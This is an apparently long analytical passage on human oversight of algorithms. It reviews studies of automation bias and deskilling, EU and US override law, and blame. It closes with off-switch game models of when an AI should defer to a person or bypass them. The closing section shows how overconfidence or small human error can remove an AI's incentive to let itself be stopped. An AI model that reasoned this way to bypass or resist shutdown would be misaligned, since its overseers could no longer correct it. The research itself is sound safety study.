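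Participants who could adjust the model also forecast better on average, because fewer of them abandoned it. Suppose the model's forecasts miss by 10 points on average, people's own by 16, and slightly adjusted ones by 11. If half of the staff accept a fixed model, the average error is 13. If 70 percent accept an adjustable one, it is 12.5. The adjustments make the model's forecasts worse, but the average error still falls because more people use the model. An employer who can require everyone to use the fixed model doesn't have this reason to allow adjustments, since requiring it would reduce the average error to 10.

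Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the experiment with online participants and mostly confirmed that control over the outcome makes people more willing to use an algorithm, though they also reported difficulties in reproducing the earlier results. Neither study shows how hospital staff or judges would behave after months with the same system. Limiting the size of changes only works for decisions that come in degrees, such as a forecast, a price or a dose, so it can't be applied to a judge's decision whether to release a defendant. A forecaster who learns that a student was ill on the day of the test may need to lower the predicted score by 30 points, so a five-point limit needs a separate procedure for broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the system doesn't take into account.

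## Whether people notice that the system is wrong

A budget of overrides, a required reason and a rule that officers may only raise a rating protect people only if somebody notices when the system is wrong. Sometimes that means spotting a single bad recommendation, as in Meehl's broken-leg case, and sometimes it means realising, before many people are harmed, that the whole system has started to fail.

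### A heart-sound system that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system is failing. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of the system's recommendations.

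The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra clue that something had broken.

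Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first ten cases to 58 percent in the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5 percent) reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed a decline.

When the AI was 90 percent accurate, participants using it were less accurate than the AI alone. In the later cases they were more accurate than the AI, so they caught some of its mistakes, but they were less accurate than unaided participants. The unaided figure comes from the half of the group who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly over the 40 cases, so harder recordings can't easily explain the decline in assisted accuracy.

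An AI that is always wrong about a yes-or-no question is as useful as one that is always right, as long as people know it is always wrong. A participant who had worked out that the AI was giving only wrong answers in the last ten cases could have got all ten right by choosing the opposite of each recommendation.

Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while its reliability dropped from 90 percent to zero. Participants who answered first lost confidence in their initial answers sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

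Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no detectable difference to the results. They also had no patient to examine, and the four sets of ten cases always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. But they worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, which a doctor on a busy ward often can't do. A real malfunction could also be much subtler than ten wrong answers in a row.

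### Failing to learn from results

The heart-sound experiment gave participants no feedback on their answers, but the two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

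The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and did nothing for either group in the other. At the end, physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100:

| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
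| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the labels saw less of the evidence that the labels were wrong. The average physician gave the useless drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only six or seven untreated for comparison. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover anyway, and still gave the useless drug a rating of 47.

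Some physicians may also have misunderstood the rating and reported the share of treated patients who recovered, instead of the improvement over no treatment. They would then have answered 70 in both experiments, which is close to the average rating for "highly sensitive" patients. This would explain why the ratings were too high, but not why they differed between two groups that recovered equally often.

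Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In practice, they would also have a patient's history. Even so, their ratings still reflected the labels after they had seen 60 outcomes.

In the experiment with the effective drug, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. A hospital probably can't find its best overseers by asking staff how much they trust AI.

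### Mistakes people would have made anyway

A doctor may make the same mistake as an AI without having copied it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to distinguish copied mistakes from coincidental ones. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor couldn't see its suggestions.

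The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of those 51 (57 percent) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. That figure overstates automation bias, because doctors also made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of the 47 consultations (40 percent) where its suggestion was wrong but hidden from them. At that rate, they would have made about 21 of the 29 mistakes on their own, so the visible suggestions account for only about eight.

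Even those eight are uncertain, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). After adjustment, the data were consistent with anything from 3 percentage points fewer matching mistakes to 37 points more.

The assistant still seems to have helped overall. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of consultations with it and 65 percent without it. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit came from the harder cases, and doctors did about eight percentage points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred doctors from looking anything up, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. One of the paper's affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

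### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In the heart-sound study, making people commit to an answer before they saw the system's didn't help. Overall, participants who judged first did about as well as those who saw the AI's answer first, but in the last ten cases they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the other group. Many who judged first must have recorded a correct diagnosis and then dropped it.

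The same procedure worked better for student teachers. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave students at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, students who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing the right plan and reason, and about 60 percent lower odds of copying the recommendation in full. When the recommendation was good, judging first made no significant difference, though the estimated effect was slightly negative.

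The students could check the recommendation against facts written in the scenario, whereas the heart-sound participants could rely only on their own hearing to judge a system they believed was 96 percent accurate. This may explain why the results differed, but neither study tested it. Other evidence is also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three methods of this general kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Thinking Twice* (2026) found that people solved more brain teasers if they tried alone before getting AI help, but the AI gave only helpful answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught bad ones.

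Judging first can cause more mistakes than it prevents when a system is usually right, and most systems are right far more often than the one in Yan's experiment. Suppose judging first prevents 20 mistakes per 100 wrong recommendations and causes two per 100 right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it prevents 100 mistakes and causes ten. If only 50 are wrong, it prevents ten and causes 19.

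An organisation that tries this should also keep the person's first answer from the system. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of ways for clinicians and AI to work together, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's assessment. In the transcripts, the clinician's answer appeared to have influenced that analysis anyway.

### Losing the skill to disagree

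People who rely on a system for long enough may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

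This was a before-and-after comparison, and the caseload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the AI switched on, which was also below the earlier rate without it, although this difference was not statistically significant. We would expect a lower rate even with the AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

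Later studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. But the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

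Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' performance may have dropped only while they were still using AI on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) provides some evidence against this. It describes a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and tracked results for three years. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, even though the hospital used AI in the others throughout.

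So one study found a loss of skill that a change in its caseload might explain, and two found none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill in clinicians only in the Polish study. The risk is plausible, but a hospital can't tell from this evidence whether its own staff will lose skill.

### Testing the overseers with planted errors

An organisation can check this most directly by giving staff some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. The heart-sound researchers did this by editing the AI's answers. A hospital could use old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, so that no planted error reaches a patient. Such experiments show that the method can reveal a problem, but not whether regular tests would make staff more vigilant at work.

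A test of whether people notice errors must also include correct recommendations, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

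Let a be the share of the system's recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that people reject, and f the share of right ones that they reject. For yes-or-no decisions, overriding changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − af

This is r(h − m) rewritten in terms that a test with planted errors can measure. Suppose people reject half of the wrong recommendations and a sixth of the right ones, and the system is right 95 percent of the time. In 1,000 cases, they fix 25 of its 50 errors but spoil about 158 of its 950 correct answers. At those rates, overrides help only if the system is right less than 75 percent of the time.

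As with override records, 20 cases give little information about one doctor, so a hospital should pool results across a department. Running the system on some cases without showing staff its output, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, also shows how many of the missed errors staff would have made on their own.

### Time and independent information

Time per case is easy to record, but it reveals careless checking more reliably than careful checking. A doctor who approves a diagnosis before the heart recording has finished playing can't have listened to all of it. In the simulated consultations, doctors spent about 11 percent longer when they had the assistant, but consultation time was not significantly linked to accuracy once the researchers accounted for who had the assistant. Using time as a warning sign of poor oversight is therefore still only a proposal.

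Staff also need something to check the recommendation against. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For each kind of recommendation, a hospital can ask what evidence the doctor could check that didn't come from the system, and how long checking would take. If the only evidence is the system's own explanation, or if checking takes as long as starting over, the doctor probably won't catch many errors. Having this evidence doesn't guarantee that people will use it, as the physicians who saw 60 patients' outcomes showed.

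### Practice without the system

Regular work without the system can measure unaided skill and may preserve it. The colonoscopy studies show that hospitals can measure this skill. Whether practice preserves it is less clear, because none of the studies compared doctors who regularly practised without AI with doctors who did not. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes periodic cases with the AI switched off, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets out requirements for maintaining competence. Those requirements are based on expert consensus rather than a trial.

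If the system helps, real patients get worse care when doctors practice without it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per hundred with AI than they had before using it. Practicing on archived or simulated cases avoids this problem, although a doctor who can diagnose from a recording may still miss things in a live examination.

### Monitoring by the institution

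Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can see patterns across many patients. Their experiment didn't test this, but a simple calculation shows why it should work better than relying on individual doctors.

Suppose a doctor is right about 80 percent of heart sounds, a system is right about 96 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 22 percent of cases. If the system's accuracy drops to 60 percent, they will disagree in 44 percent. A doctor who sees ten patients would then expect about four disagreements instead of two, but would see four or more about one time in six even if the system's accuracy had not dropped. A hospital that pools 500 cases would see disagreements rise from about 112 to 220, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

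The hospital can count disagreements properly only if doctors record their own answers before they see the system's. Judging first is therefore useful even where it doesn't improve individual decisions. The Japanese hospital tracked its doctors' detection rates with a related method. It kept a running total of how far results differed from what was expected, so that a small but lasting change would gradually show up.

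A rise in disagreements wouldn't show whether the system or the doctors had got worse, so someone would still have to check a sample of the disputed cases against a reliable diagnosis. The hospital can take over noticing a general malfunction, but it still needs the doctor to notice when a patient has an unusual condition that the system doesn't take into account, because the count of disagreements wouldn't show this.

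## What the law requires and who is blamed

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the staff who oversee an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Staff must be able to reject a single output, and the organisation must suspend the system if it seems dangerous. A hospital can divide the work in much the same way, with doctors watching for unusual patients while the hospital watches for a failing system.

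### Overrides under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and the courts (Annex III), and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The article mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it.

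The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must then choose the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* says they need competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that let its staff override the system but discouraged them from doing so, as some managers in Poland's employment service did, would probably break this rule. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short to show whether many overrides were right, since a borrower may take years to repay or default.

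Free override clearly satisfies Article 14, and a ban on overrides is hard to reconcile with it. Justified override probably satisfies it too, because nothing in the text forbids asking for a reason, although an approval that arrives too late to matter would defeat the purpose. An organisation can reserve overrides for certain people, because only those it assigns to oversight have the power. A yearly cap is more doubtful, because someone who has used up their overrides can't reject the next output. A one-way rule like Spain's is also doubtful, because officers can't reject a rating they think is too high. The Act excludes military systems, and aircraft come under separate aviation law, so the locked controls in fighter jets and Airbus's hard limits don't break Article 14.

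Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because an overseer can know about the bias and still have no independent way to check an answer.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Here the second approval is needed to follow the system, whereas with a prescribing alert it is needed to override the system. Suppose a system makes 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of the matches they review. One reviewer would let 20 through, and two who judge independently would let through only four. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, or if both mistake the same lookalikes, the number stays close to 20. Police, border and asylum authorities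 are exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, which is a large exception because they are among the most likely users.

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an older system for years without meeting Article 14.

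### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

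This right belongs to the person affected, and it corrects different mistakes than an operator's power to override does. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 50 applicants and wrongly approves 50 others. If ten of those refused ask for a human review and the reviewer reverses eight of the refusals, 42 wrong refusals remain. All 50 wrong approvals also remain, because people who get a loan don't contest the decision. An officer who could override decisions before they took effect might catch both kinds of mistake.

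A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the software produces. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered the case of drivers Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found Uber had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. So even when a loan officer is formally free to override a score, the law may still treat the decision as automated if the officer relies heavily on the score.

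The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, partly by letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they need the European Parliament's agreement to change the law.

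### American rules that reserve a decision for a human

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14 or Article 22, but some states reserve particular decisions for people. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified clinician must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so it appears to leave insurers free to automate them. A similar Arizona law, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and use independent medical judgement.

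A 2020 Washington State law lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to alter the decision.

Insurers had human reviewers before these laws, so the details of the review matter. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. California's law would forbid such a review because a doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. However, a regulator would need the insurer's time records to prove a violation.

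The main laws leave these choices open:

| Rule | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | GDPR Article 22 | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Allowed | Allowed, if staff really decide | Allowed |
| Justified override | Probably allowed | Allowed, if staff really decide | Doubtful if a clinician needs permission to reject a denial |
| Override by certain people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if they are qualified clinicians |
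| Capped overrides | Doubtful | Decisions beyond the cap may count as automated | Not allowed for denials |
| One-way override | Doubtful | Decisions staff can't change may count as automated | Probably allowed if software can only approve |
| No override | Hard to justify | Only under an exception | Probably allowed for approvals, not for denials |

The entries for the AI Act are readings of its text, since courts can't apply Article 14 before the end of 2027.

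### Should the law require a human at all?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. (Crootof and colleagues cite this survey for their figure of more than forty American policies, although not all of its documents are American.) Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Green argues that human oversight policies wrongly assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, when most research finds that they can't. Green's second objection is that if a human reviewer therefore makes an unreliable algorithm look safe, an agency can adopt a tool it should have rejected and then blame the reviewer when it fails.

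Poor oversight can still be better than none, as it seems to have been with Michigan's fraud system. A legal requirement also gives people something to enforce, as it did for the Uber drivers. But Green doesn't propose letting algorithms decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then win public approval. By that standard, Michigan should not have used its system, even with reviewers.

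Green's proposal is difficult in practice because an agency may be unable to show how well its staff oversee a system until they have used it. A randomised trial like the one in Dane County could supply the evidence before the agency commits to the system. The agency should also have to show how many mistakes its staff make now, or a bad manual process could survive because nobody has proved that its replacement is good.

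Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that lawmakers judge AI by its failures and rarely ask whether people fail more. In Lobel's view, the law should encourage or require the use of a system that does better than people, and sometimes forbid human intervention. One of Lobel's examples is a California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the vetoes and cites evidence that a driver's override could make the trucks less safe.

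Some of the evidence in earlier sections supports Lobel. In the ear study, clinicians who could reject the AI's diagnoses made more mistakes than the AI alone, and a law requiring their involvement would preserve those mistakes. But two of Lobel's examples are weaker than they look. One is the US road safety agency's figure that human error accounts for 94 percent of serious crashes. The agency was counting the last failure in the chain of events before each crash, and warned against treating it as the cause. The figure also doesn't show how many of those crashes a self-driving vehicle would avoid, or how many new ones it would cause.

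The other example is aviation, where aircraft at high altitude may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if they have accurate instruments and use the autopilot. Lobel calls this a rule that takes humans out of the loop. But pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, and may have to if they need to climb in response to a collision warning. The rule requires them to use automation normally but lets them override it. This is less drastic than forbidding intervention and may get most of the benefit.

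The best argument against banning human intervention is that a system can be better than humans on average but worse in cases the law could have identified, such as the new products at the car parts retailer. Lobel could fairly answer that requiring a human in every case doesn't account for such differences either.

Combining people and algorithms creates new problems, such as automation bias or confusion over who is in control. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers miss this when they see a weakness in an algorithm, add a person who is supposed to be good at that task, and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide, but they want lawmakers to state what the person is for and then regulate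 the whole arrangement, including the software, the training and the workload, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

The person's purpose affects which override rule makes sense. Someone correcting errors needs time, independent information and the power to change the result. Someone protecting the dignity of the person affected must listen and explain, which they can do after the decision. Someone slowing the process down may need only the power to delay it. California's law is fairly specific, since it names who must decide and what they must consider. Article 14 is vaguer and leaves much of the choice to providers and deployers.

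That vagueness is defensible because a legislature can't write a separate job description for every hospital and benefits office. But a clear job description doesn't make the job possible. If a law told reviewers to correct errors but gave them ten seconds per case, Green's objection would still apply in full. The three positions can be combined. A lawmaker could name the person's task, as Crootof and colleagues suggest, require evidence that people can do it, as Green does, and consider Lobel's alternative where they can't.

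### How blame changes what people do

A formal right to override has little effect if using it is dangerous for the person who holds it. Let q be the chance, in the person's own judgement, that the system is wrong in a yes-or-no case. Let B be the blame they would get for a mistaken override and C the blame for following the system into a mistake. Someone who wants only to avoid blame will override when

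q > B / (B + C)

If wrongly overriding the system and wrongly following it bring equal blame, a person trying to minimize blame will override whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding brings nine times as much blame as wrongly following, they will override only when they are more than 90 percent sure the system is wrong. In 100 cases where they accurately put the chance that it is wrong at 70 percent, they will follow it every time and make about 70 mistakes, whereas overriding every time would lead to about 30. If following the system brings no blame, they will never override.

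Experiments suggest that American jurors may create this imbalance. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. A doctor who knew these results and cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have a reason to follow standard advice but little reason to reject unusual advice.

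In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested whether people blame a radiologist more for a missed diagnosis when an AI had caught it. Participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and was sued. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 73 percent did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The share was lower when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A hospital that records its AI's false-alarm rate could therefore help its doctors defend reasonable overrides.

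In both experiments the patient was always harmed, and it can be rational to think worse of someone who ignored a correct warning. The participants also read short summaries by themselves, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The studies are better evidence of what doctors have to fear than of what courts will do. But fear is enough to change behaviour, as it seems to do among bail judges near an election.

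People can also be blamed for failing to override a system when they had little chance of doing so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can likewise absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it was closed because the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

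The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a more mixed case. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit the pedestrian, and its safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified the person as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving. The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep drivers from losing attention. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. The driver could have watched the road and braked, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had designed a job that people are bad at, watching a car drive itself for hours.

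The EU's rules could shift blame onto either the person overseeing an AI system or the company that made it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. A provider can therefore protect itself by writing demanding instructions that a busy nurse has no time to follow. But a revised EU directive on defective products, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a maker whose defective system injures someone can't pay the victim less on the grounds that somebody else, such as a doctor, failed to step in. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan.

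An organisation can make its own discipline fairer before any court is involved. It should review a sample of cases in which staff followed the system as well as cases in which they overrode it, and judge both by what the person could have known at the time. It can also plant errors to find out what staff can reasonably be expected to catch. If half of a nurse's trained colleagues miss the same error under the same workload, punishing the nurse won't fix the problem, and the managers who set the workload are more to blame.

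## Models of when to defer to a more capable system

Tests with planted errors may show that staff are right less often than the system they oversee. This will probably become more common as systems improve, and few organisations have much experience of it. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of a person and a machine sharing a decision. These models help show when a person's review still improves the result, and whether a system designed to serve people would let them stop it.

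### The off-switch game

The best-known model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering a single action. Its goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what the person wants. Call the action's value to the person U, which may be positive or negative. The robot has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U
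- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- wait, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off

A person who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. In every possible case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average can't be lower than the value of acting or of stopping. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both, even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

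Real people make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and a perfect reviewer would raise that to 7 by stopping every bad action. A reviewer who makes the wrong choice at rate e, for good and bad actions alike, loses some of the good actions and lets through some of the bad ones, so review is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. The table compares this system with a more reliable one, and with one that is equally reliable but whose rare mistakes are disastrous:

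| | Unreliable system | Reliable system | Reliable system, rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is good (+10) | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Value of a bad action | −20 | −20 | −1,000 |
| Acting alone | 1 | 8.5 | −40.5 |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review by a person who errs at rate e | 7 − 13e | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5 − 59.5e |
| Review is the best option if e is below | about 46% | about 10% | about 16% |

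A reviewer who errs 20 percent of the time raises the unreliable system's value per action from 1 to 4.4, but lowers the reliable system's from 8.5 to 7.4. The third system would lose 2.4 per action even with review, so it is better not to use it.

People's two error rates usually differ. Let p be the chance that an action is good, G the gain from a good action and L the loss from a bad one. If reviewers stop a share c of the bad actions and a share f of the good ones, review beats acting alone when

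(1 − p)cL > pfG

This is the formula for planted errors, with a loss assigned to each kind of mistake. Suppose reviewers stop half of the bad actions and a sixth of the good ones, which are roughly the rates in the pilot study, whose participants were mostly nurses. They would reduce the third system's average loss per action from 40.5 to about 17. An organisation that checked only whether the system did better with review than without it would consider this a success and keep using a system it should switch off.

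The game also leaves out the staff time that review takes. A perfect reviewer adds only one unit per action to the reliable system, raising it from 8.5 to 9.5, so even perfect review isn't worthwhile if the staff time for each review is worth more than one unit.

### When the system estimates its own reliability

An organisation can put measured error rates into these formulas, but the robot in the game has to rely on its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the unreliable system in the table wrongly uses the reliable system's figures for itself, and its reviewer errs 20 percent of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 7.4, so it acts. The actual values are 1 for acting and 4.4 for waiting.

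Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate how a robot's confidence affects its incentive to wait. If its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

σ² × E[s] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here, s is how steeply the person's chance of approving an action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because overrides carry information about what the person wants. The second term is what it would expect to lose if overrides were random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and the robot has less reason to wait.

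A robot that is completely certain will defer only to a person who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer to a person who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a badly designed system might treat a competent adult the same way.

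The model of human error is also generous, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the 737 MAX crashes, the lives of everyone aboard were at stake, but that didn't help the crews identify the fault.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little human error can remove an AI's incentive to defer. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob does better by not asking once e exceeds about 1.2 percent. People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves, so a rate that high is easy to imagine.

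Rob would be right to ignore Alice if its initial beliefs about hotels were sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to make a system safe even if its designers had described human preferences badly. Neth points out that the designers would still have to get the system's initial beliefs right.

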